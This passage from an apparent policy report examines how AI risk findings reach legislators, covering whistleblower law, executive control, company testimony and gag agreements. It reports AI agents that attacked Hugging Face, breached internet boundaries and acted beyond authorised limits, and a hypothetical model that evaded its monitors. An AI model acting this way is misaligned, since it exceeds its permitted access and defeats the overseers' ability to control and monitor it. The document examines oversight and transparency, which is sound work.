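Section 2302(b)(13) bars managers from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement or policy on staff unless it includes a notice that it does not override their rights to communicate with Congress and report wrongdoing. It also bars them from enforcing one that restricts staff from reporting the listed kinds of wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. CAISI could not, for example, use a confidentiality form to stop an evaluator from reporting a dangerous test result to a Senate committee.

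Congress also protects these communications through an appropriations rider, a condition attached to a spending law, which it has renewed year after year. The rider bars the government from paying the salary of an official who prevents, or threatens to prevent, another employee from communicating with a member or committee about that employee's job or agency. The communication need not concern wrongdoing, so the rider covers routine technical facts that the whistleblower statute does not.

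Richard Foster's case showed how little the rider can do. In 2003 Foster was the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress was debating a prescription drug benefit, and his estimates of its cost were far higher than the figure members had. Foster's superior, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire him if he gave them to members without permission. The bill passed, and members learned of the higher estimates only after the vote. In September 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the government should not have paid Scully's salary while he was blocking Foster. But a Justice Department opinion had already supported Scully's authority, and the auditors had no power to recover the money.

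### The executive's constitutional objection

Administrations of both parties have argued that these laws can go too far. They reason that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who must be able to supervise the people who carry it out. They also argue that privileged and classified information belongs to the government, and that if any employee could hand it over, a subordinate could give away a privilege that only the president may claim. When President Obama signed the 2009 spending law, he said the rider did not detract from his authority to have agencies "supervise, control, and correct" employees' communications with Congress where these would be unlawful or reveal confidential information.

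Defenders of the laws reply that Congress creates the agencies, pays for them and needs to know what they find in order to legislate. The laws also leave the president's privilege intact, because he can still claim it openly and defend the claim. They restrict unannounced orders from managers that Congress may never learn about.

The objection is fairly strong when an employee wants to disclose military plans or advice to the president. It is much weaker for an unclassified test result, since the president has no recognised privilege over facts simply because they might embarrass the administration. Obama's statement covered only unlawful or confidential communications.

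The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress may limit the president's control of classified information in this way. In 1988 a district judge struck down a spending restriction on secrecy agreements for federal staff, holding that it intruded on that control. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 1989 and told the lower court not to decide the constitutional question unless it had to.

A recent ruling on dismissals gives defenders of these laws some help. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the Trump administration's argument that the Civil Service Reform Act, the 1978 law behind most of these job protections, usurps presidential power. He warned that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). His ruling does not bind other courts, and the case did not concern disclosures to Congress.

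### The Pentagon's memo on contact with Congress

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tightened its own rules on 15 October 2025. A memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg (Department of War, 2025), required staff, including commanders and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to get approval from the legislative affairs office before any official interaction with members of Congress. The requirement covered answers to congressional requests, informal views and technical help with drafting bills. This was stricter than the White House budget office's rule, which lets officials help a committee draft a bill as long as they report the request.

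The memo exempted the department's inspector general, and its last page preserved employees' rights and obligations under any statute on whistleblowing or communications with Congress. An analyst in the department could therefore still contact a committee in a personal capacity, although a cautious one might not rely on this exception after reading the first page's warning about "unauthorized engagements". The Pentagon defended the review as internal and said it "does not change how or from whom Congress receives information", according to Axios' *Hegseth* (2025).

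The memo does not apply to CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department. It could matter more if the testing of dangerous models moves to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has a role in the new Super Intelligence Force.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Schedule Policy/Career is a federal job category for career staff who influence policy. The government can dismiss these employees at will, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal staff. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the government's employment rules, issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule took effect on 9 March, but it moved no one into the category until the president chose the posts.

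He did so in June, through the order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026). It moved about 8,000 people in more than 4,800 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM had first estimated. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) cites OPM's figure that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The Commerce Department was among the five with the most listed positions. According to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*, most of the job titles were managerial, but the list also included scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and roles that involve AI.

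It is not publicly clear whether any CAISSI post is on the list. A senior manager there is more likely to be on it than a junior evaluator. The list may grow, since the administration has not ruled out adding posts (WXXI News, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026). Job advertisements analyzed in the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* suggest that the category already extends well beyond people who influence policy.

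The rule leaves covered staff the right to speak to Congress but changes who enforces it. The whistleblower statute excludes positions that the government has exempted from normal hiring rules because of their confidential or policy-making character, and the president's order declared that every listed position had that character. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) explained that the Office of Special Counsel used to investigate retaliation against whistleblowers in these positions, but each agency must now write its own policy for doing so. The agency's head or general counsel will decide the complaints, according to National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a commentary that opposes the rule. At the Commerce Department, a political appointee could therefore rule on whether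 the department had retaliated.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the category does not interfere with whistleblower protections. Everett Kelley, who leads the largest federal employees' union, said workers would now be afraid to speak out. Retaliation remains forbidden, as Kupor said, but the ban protects staff less when the accused agency judges the case. OPM officials also said staff could still sue in a district court over discrimination or retaliation. This option is more limited than it sounds, because OPM's rule cites a 1988 Supreme Court decision that barred employees excluded from the normal appeals system from challenging their removal in court. Staff might still be able to bring constitutional claims.

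Even an evaluator outside the new category may now have fewer independent places to appeal. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who dropped his legal challenge after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. In July 2026 OPM finalised rules that move several other kinds of appeal from the board to itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

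Several unions and advocacy groups are challenging Schedule Policy/Career. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists one suit, filed in Washington in February 2025, as ongoing. A network of former Justice Department staff filed a supporting brief in October 2026 (Justice Connection, 2026, *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*). The rule remained in force while the case continued.

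### Secrecy for national security

Amos Toh, the Brennan Center lawyer who linked the national security framing of model safety to secrecy, also told the Associated Press that this framing overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions of such importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". His evidence is mainly the president's appointments to the Super Intelligence Force, which show a change of emphasis but not that anyone has classified a particular evaluation.

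Governments have good reasons to keep some evaluations secret. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may contain instructions for making one. A report on a cyberattack may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing exactly how a model evaded its monitors could help others defeat them. Evaluators may also need classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether a model's answers would work.

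The reasons for secrecy mostly apply to methods and details. Officials can usually tell a committee that a model evaded its monitors, how serious the failure was, and whether anyone has fixed it, without explaining how to repeat it. If the conclusion itself is dangerous to publish, the committee can hear it in a closed session. Officials who withhold it even from a cleared committee need a better reason than the danger of publication.

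### The test case in three versions

If the CAISSI evaluator wants to tell someone in Congress that the model evaded its monitors, what the evaluator may do depends on the status of the finding.

| Status of the finding | A committee | An individual member | An inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Yes, in a secure closed session; protection depends on who classified it | Legally risky | Yes, through a secure channel |
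| A company's trade secret | Yes, most safely after an official request | Probably, but with less certainty | Yes |
| Merely unpublished | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the finding is classified, the evaluator cannot discuss it at a public hearing, and the proper response is to offer to answer in a closed session. If the commerce secretary classified the finding, and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods, the whistleblower statute protects an evaluator who tells the committee about a serious danger. If Jay Clayton classified it as director of national intelligence, that protection does not apply, because his office belongs to the intelligence community. A change in who leads the Super Intelligence Force could therefore affect an evaluator's legal position without any change in the law. Reporting to an individual member of Congress is riskier than reporting to the committee, because the statute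 mentions "Congress" and its committees but not individual members, and the executive may argue that the member has no need to know.

If the company claims the finding as a trade secret, the evaluator can reduce the legal risk by disclosing the result without describing the technology. Saying that a model evaded its monitors in one test reveals little that a competitor could use, while explaining how the monitors work might reveal a great deal. The evaluator's legal position is strongest when the committee has officially requested the information. An evaluator who approaches one member privately relies more heavily on section 7211 and the whistleblower statute, and no court has clearly decided whether those laws count as legal authorisation under the Trade Secrets Act.

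If CAISSI has simply not published the finding, no secrecy law forbids the evaluator to tell any of the three. A manager's instruction to wait for publication would conflict with section 7211 and the appropriations rider. Protection against dismissal is less certain because the evaluator would need a reasonable belief that the finding showed a substantial and specific danger or one of the other listed wrongs. Courts consider how likely and how imminent the harm is, and one failure in a controlled test may not be enough. The evaluator's case would be stronger if the company were about to release the model with the same monitors.

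In every version, the inspector general is the safest person for staff to disclose to, but cannot make the centre publish anything. For especially serious problems, the inspector general can send an urgent report to the head of the department, who must pass it to Congress within seven days.

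## The people AI companies send to speak for them

A company witness faces fewer formal rules than a government evaluator. The White House budget office does not clear an AI company's testimony, but no law as broad as section 7211 gives the company's staff a right to inform Congress. The company decides whom to send, helps write the statement and chooses which follow-up questions to answer. It can mislead a committee this way even if everything its witness says is true.

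### Choosing and preparing the witness

Committees like to hear from chief executives but often get someone else. In late 2025 the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about a Chinese hacking campaign that had used the company's AI, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack*. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at the December hearing instead. Members may have learned more from Graham than they would have from Amodei, because Graham's team studies what the models can do, but a company is equally free to send someone who knows less.

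The House requires witnesses from outside government to fill in a disclosure form, on which Graham (2025) named Anthropic as the organisation he represented. Witnesses must also disclose federal grants and foreign payments, but not who drafted their statement or rehearsed their answers with them. Members therefore cannot tell from the form how much of the testimony is the witness's own.

Rehearsal is normal and often harmless. House rules allow a witness to bring a lawyer to the hearing, but lawyers do more of their work beforehand, when they collect likely questions, stage a mock hearing and remove phrases that a plaintiff could quote in court. The resulting answers can be legally safe but tell the listener very little. The law firm WilmerHale helped the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania prepare for a House hearing on campus antisemitism in December 2023. When asked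 whether calling for the genocide of Jews would break their universities' rules, both said it depended on the context. No AI company has published an account of its own rehearsals, so their effect on AI testimony can only be inferred.

### The New York hearing

At the New York City Council's hearing of 5 October 2026, company witnesses and former employees spoke to the same legislators, so their testimony can be compared directly. The council sat as a Committee of the Whole, a committee of all 51 members, for the first time since 2022, as Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. The session lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Meta agreed to take part, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

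Each company picked its own witness (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). All four testified under oath by video link. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". The answers in the table come from KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) and from ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

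| Company | Witness | Post | Answer on the size of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations | She did not know, and even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team | The company had worked on measuring risks for four years and publishes estimates for certain threats |
| Google | Alice Friend | Director of AI and emerging technology policy | The science is not rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks |
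| Meta | Shane Cahill | AI policy director for legislation | He did not want to be imprecise |

Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best". That was harsh, because Dwyer went on to say that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control, which is a demanding standard. The obvious follow-up question is whether OpenAI had made that case for the models it was then training.

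Two of the former employees did estimate the risk. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These are personal judgements, and Friend was right that no established method can confirm them. But the company witnesses were also more reserved than Amodei, one of their industry's leaders, who told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". An employee who gives a number under oath commits the company to it, so company witnesses have less room to offer a hunch than a chief executive at a conference.

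Menin asked the witnesses to commit their companies not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, that outside parties and the American and British governments helped with its evaluations, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again. This may all be true, but Menin had asked whether someone else's test could stop a release, and Dwyer's answer left that decision with OpenAI.

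Dwyer, OpenAI's sworn witness, could not tell the council whether the company had dismissed its three safety researchers for sharing information. Only days before, a company spokesperson had told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The council therefore learned less about the dismissals from Dwyer than newspaper readers had learned from the spokesperson, although she may have been right to decline to vouch for something she had not seen.

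The former employees talked more about how people inside the companies behave. Coxon, who came voluntarily, said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner, who testified under subpoena, said he had tried to influence a Google contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed. This is one side of a dispute, and Dafoe or Larter could have confirmed or corrected it, but Google had sent Friend instead.

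Daniel Kokotajlo, also under subpoena, said that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI took days to find out what the agents were doing. He had left the company long before the attack and was drawing on published accounts. Before the hearing, an OpenAI executive had written to the council that the company tests its models and monitors "for failures of our safeguards", according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Both could be right, because OpenAI did monitor its agents but the monitoring did not stop them in time. If the council had heard only from the executive, it would not have known to ask about the delay.

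Graham was the only company witness who leads technical work, and his answers differed modestly from the others'. He said that Anthropic publishes reports, which council members could look up, on how likely it thinks certain threats are, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity. He also called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process. But, like the other three, he offered no overall figure, and any policy executive could have said, as he did, that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation". Graham's technical knowledge would matter more if a member asked about a particular test, such as how often Anthropic's monitors miss a violation, because he could hardly say that the subject was outside his job.

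Company witnesses sometimes say things that work against the industry's interests. Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe. But that was already OpenAI's public position, so the council learned nothing from her admission about events inside the company.

### Representative Casar's letters

Written questions give a company more control than a hearing does, because it can take weeks to answer and nobody can interrupt. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 other House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. They asked for detailed logs of what the agents had done and set a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*).

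In the letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, the members asked, among other things, whether OpenAI evaluated its models on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. They also asked whether the models had managed to "disable, disconnect, or evade" OpenAI's monitoring or safety controls, in this incident "or in any prior test". The committee in the test case asks almost exactly this second question.

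OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, OpenAI promised to watch more closely which digital tools its models use and said it had made it harder for them to reach the internet during safety tests. It was also building automated shutdown systems, which it had already described in public (The Next Web, 2026). For much of the rest, OpenAI referred the members to published material, including a conference talk, a blog post and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

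Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient. He complained that the company had not released the logs and listed the questions he considered unanswered, among them:

- how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during training or testing
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as the press had reported, which no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied"
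- how often in the past year a model used inside the company had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone
- whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency

OpenAI had said a good deal about an attack that was already public and its plans to prevent another. Casar's list mostly concerns how often similar things had happened before, which legislators would need to know to judge whether the Hugging Face attack was an exception. A footnote in OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but Casar wrote that the company had declined to describe or count them.

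Casar was also dissatisfied with the outside assessments. He noted that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first breached the company's internet boundary on 26 May.

Casar is a critic of the company, and the list reflects his own reading of its reply. Some of his demands were for promises, such as a commitment to safeguards that would "guarantee no recurrence", which no honest company could give. But his question about monitoring in earlier tests was factual, and OpenAI was in a position to know the answer.

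Anthropic received a similar letter in August and a similar complaint in September. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the company had not said how many times a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic had assured the members that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented its three incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

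On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, this time mainly about the dismissed researchers. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned warnings from two of its employees, an omission the lawmakers had not known about in September. According to the New York Times account they relied on, the employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

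If the newspaper's account is right, the omission was serious, because it made a failure that staff had predicted look like a surprise. It was still probably lawful. The monitoring questions in the August letter were about what the systems did, so OpenAI could have answered them all without mentioning what its employees had said. The false-statements law also may not cover a reply to Casar, who was writing with a group of minority members and not for a committee.

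The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the signatories could not compel one. On the day of the letter, the company announced that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That result may be sound, but OpenAI chose when to announce it and had not yet answered the August question about earlier tests.

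### Meta's child-safety research

In New York and in the Casar letters, the companies were deciding what to tell legislators about facts they already had. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made a more serious allegation to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 September 2025. They had studied how people use Meta's virtual-reality products, and they alleged that the company's lawyers had shaped the research itself before anyone outside Meta could see it.

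Sattizahn said that his team had found evidence in Germany of adults making sexual demands of children in virtual reality, and that Meta had told the researchers to erase it. Savage told the senators that she could not say what share of children were harmed in virtual reality because Meta had not allowed her to find out. If she was right, even an honest Meta witness could not have given them a figure.

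The Washington Post had reported the day before on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. After Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal research in 2021, Meta's lawyers reportedly told researchers they could reduce the risk of sensitive work by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or by writing up findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

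Meta rejected the allegations. A spokesperson said that they rested on documents selectively leaked to create a false narrative, and that Meta had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people. The company said it had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects that included young people's safety and well-being. As for the deleted material, it said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

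Meta's approval of 180 studies rebuts the charge that it banned research but not the charge that lawyers edited it, since the same lawyers could have reviewed all 180. The point about privacy is stronger, because deleting a child's data to comply with the law could look like a cover-up to a researcher who had not heard the lawyers' reasons. The subcommittee heard only the two former employees that day, and their testimony did not establish how often lawyers changed findings.

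The researchers' evidence was about virtual reality, and nobody has documented the same practice in an AI company's safety testing, but the incentive is similar. A written finding that monitors failed could help a plaintiff or a regulator, and a company can reduce that risk by describing the failure vaguely from the start. A policy executive who later reads the summary would unknowingly pass on the vagueness.

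### The case for one authorised voice

One reasonable argument for letting companies control who speaks for them is accuracy. A researcher who ran one test may not know that a colleague repeated it with a different result, or that engineers have since fixed the fault it revealed. A single witness who has consulted every team can give a fuller account, and legislators can hold the company to it.

Companies also have good security reasons to limit what staff say. Logs from a cyberattack can contain passwords and working methods of attack. The companies guard their models' internal designs even from outsiders they trust. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to its employees' but excluded "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks. An employee who answers a senator spontaneously might reveal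 something harmful without realising it.

Company lawyers also worry about litigation. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party in a lawsuit can use against a company what its employees said about their work while employed there. An offhand remark to a committee about a "reckless" test could become evidence in a negligence claim years later. A company has a legitimate interest, too, in not prejudging its own unfinished investigation.

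The need for accuracy justifies careful preparation, but not sending a person who cannot answer. If accuracy were the main aim, OpenAI could have sent Dwyer with someone who knew about the dismissals and the Hugging Face attack. Security is a good reason to withhold raw logs or show them to members in private, but it does not explain all of the gaps in the Casar correspondence. Telling Congress how many times models had escaped their limits would not help an attacker.

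The effect of litigation on testimony is harder to assess from outside. Litigation may explain why a company avoids describing its own conduct as a failure, and it gives lawyers a reason to prefer silence whenever the law permits it. But legislators cannot tell whether a company left something out for legal reasons or to avoid embarrassment unless the company tells them. A company that wrote "we are not answering question 8 because of pending litigation" would protect itself almost as well without misleading anyone.

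There is good evidence that these practices leave legislators knowing less than the company does. The evidence that companies intend to mislead is weaker, consisting mainly of the Meta researchers' contested allegations and a newspaper's account of what OpenAI's executives told two employees. Dwyer's answers in New York are what one would expect from an honest policy executive speaking about events she took no part in.

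### The company witness in the test case

The company in the test case sends its head of policy, who has read a summary that describes the failed test as a "minor monitoring issue, resolved". Before the hearing, the lawyers prepare an answer about monitoring, which says that the company uses several layers of monitors and constantly improves them. The answer is accurate, and the lawyers don't need to mention the test to the witness.

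When a committee asks whether a model has ever evaded its monitors, the company's head of policy gives a prepared answer. If a member presses for a yes or no, they say, "Not that I'm aware of, but I'd be happy to follow up in writing." This may be sincere, and it would be very difficult to prosecute as false testimony.

The committee's written follow-up question is riskier for the company because the lawyers drafting the reply will have to ask the people who ran the test. The company will then know that the answer is yes, so a flat "no" would be knowingly false. But the lawyers can still give a literally true reply about released models, or refer the committee to a public safety report that does not mention the test.

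If the company sent the researcher who ran the test, the researcher could not claim to be unaware when asked the same question, and would have to admit the failure, openly refuse to answer, or lie. A researcher who admitted it might add that it happened once, under artificial conditions, and that the team had repaired the monitors. The committee would then have both the fact and the company's explanation.

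A committee usually cannot choose whom a company sends, but it can ask the head of policy, "Who at your company would know the answer, and will you let us speak to that person?" A policy executive will normally know which team runs the tests, so "I don't know" would be a much less convincing answer to this question.

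## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

An AI company researcher who could answer a legislative committee's questions has almost certainly signed a contract limiting what staff may reveal. A committee that identifies such a researcher still has to work out what the contract forbids and whether a court would enforce it against someone who talks to a legislator.

### What the two agreements forbid

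A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, such as unpublished test results, source code or plans for new models, and usually stops applying to information once it is public. A non-disparagement agreement protects the company's reputation by forbidding criticism, generally even when the criticism is true, based on published facts or only an opinion.

A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a confidentiality agreement because it also covers criticism based on information the signer didn't learn at work. Suppose a former OpenAI engineer reads about the Hugging Face attack in a newspaper and tells a senator that OpenAI was careless. The engineer has disparaged the company without revealing any secret.

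Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024, but he remained under a non-disclosure agreement, as *OpenAI Exodus* noted. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company but not reveal confidential evidence for that judgement. Legislators who hear a judgement without the evidence have to take it on trust.

### Equity, severance pay and arbitration

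A company can sue someone who breaks either agreement, but it often has cheaper ways to enforce them.

AI companies pay many researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Equity "vests" once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity, it can do so without going to court, and the former employee has to sue to get it back. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, said that OpenAI used to threaten this in its sign-on agreements against anyone fired for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Equity that isn't cancelled can still be hard to turn into money, because a private company largely decides when holders may sell.

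Employers offer severance pay in exchange for a departing employee's silence, and the contract may set a penalty for each breach. The offer often comes just after a dismissal, when the employee most needs the money.

Many contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and hearings are normally closed. Under some arbitration rules, an emergency arbitrator can, within days, order a person to stop speaking, before anyone has decided whether the contract is valid. US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias, and not for ordinary legal mistakes.

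### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's departing staff faced an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity.

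Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Few people would do the same, so a committee that heard only from those who refused would have a very small and unusual sample of former staff.

Within days of Piper's first report, Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). A few days later, Piper published documents, some signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. In two cases she reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign. Altman may not have read the clause, but he had approved papers that contained it.

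The company then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout*, a commentary from the same weeks, pointed out that nobody outside could confirm that every former employee had received the message, because anyone who had not would still be unable to say so. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, the release also excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had promised not to criticise the employee too.

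OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel former employees' vested equity, and it withdrew the threat within about a week of the first report. But the threat kept people quiet while it was in place, and OpenAI withdrew it only after journalists had obtained the documents.

### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies to do four things:

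- stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish critics
- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed

The letter's signatories accepted that people raising concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts and the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

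The next challenge to OpenAI's agreements was based on a law. On 1 July, following a formal complaint, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that staff had needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and had waived the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips.

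One OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the contracts sent the message "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, who has long scrutinized such agreements, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 that he was concerned they "may be stifling" protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley 2024). The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements, and the allegations remain unproven. The exit terms are better established, because Altman admitted that the equity provision existed.

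### What the companies tell their staff now

OpenAI's current policy is the most explicit. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) told staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", named Congress as an example, and said they need not notify the company first. It promised protection from retaliation to anyone who reports in good faith. The policy lists weaknesses in monitoring among the safety concerns staff may raise.

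The same document lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, along with taking documents out of the company's computer systems "unless protected by law". OpenAI does not explain exactly when a report to Congress becomes an unauthorised disclosure. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), OpenAI had said that staff could provide documents and take part in an investigation or hearing, but the 2026 text does not repeat this wording. It covers current staff and contractors, and former employees only where EU whistleblower law requires it.

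AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company, but warned that a policy creates enforceable rights only if the company says so and its employment contracts do not disclaim them. Most US employment contracts let the employer dismiss staff without giving a reason. OpenAI's policy is therefore useful evidence in a dispute, but a weaker safeguard than a statute.

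Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though it said it never linked them to equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in 2024 that anyone who had signed was free to say so, but that the company would honour mutual agreements. Anthropic said it was removing the terms from its standard contracts and would not enforce existing ones against people raising safety concerns. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it handles dangerous capabilities, it promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. It describes the current version's governance commitments as similar. Its published whistleblowing policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only breaches of the scaling policy. The company's other reporting rules were not public when AIWI reviewed it.

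The most visible current dispute is at Google DeepMind. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, published the non-disparagement clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said the clause had no exemption for protected disclosures and that he had complained formally in September without result. Current staff then found the same clause in their own contracts.

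A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, Google said it had removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires. Staff also want existing contracts amended, for legal certainty, but Google has not said whether it will do this. An internal message is easier to withdraw than a contract term, and it may not reassure a researcher deciding whether to answer a legislator.

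AIWI found in January 2026 that Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy. xAI had said that it has a policy but keeps it private, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). A private policy may be good, but a legislative committee that has not seen it cannot hold the company to it.

### Contract terms that the law will not enforce

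SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, provides that "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the commission's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from communicating with the commission. The rule also applies to privately held companies such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

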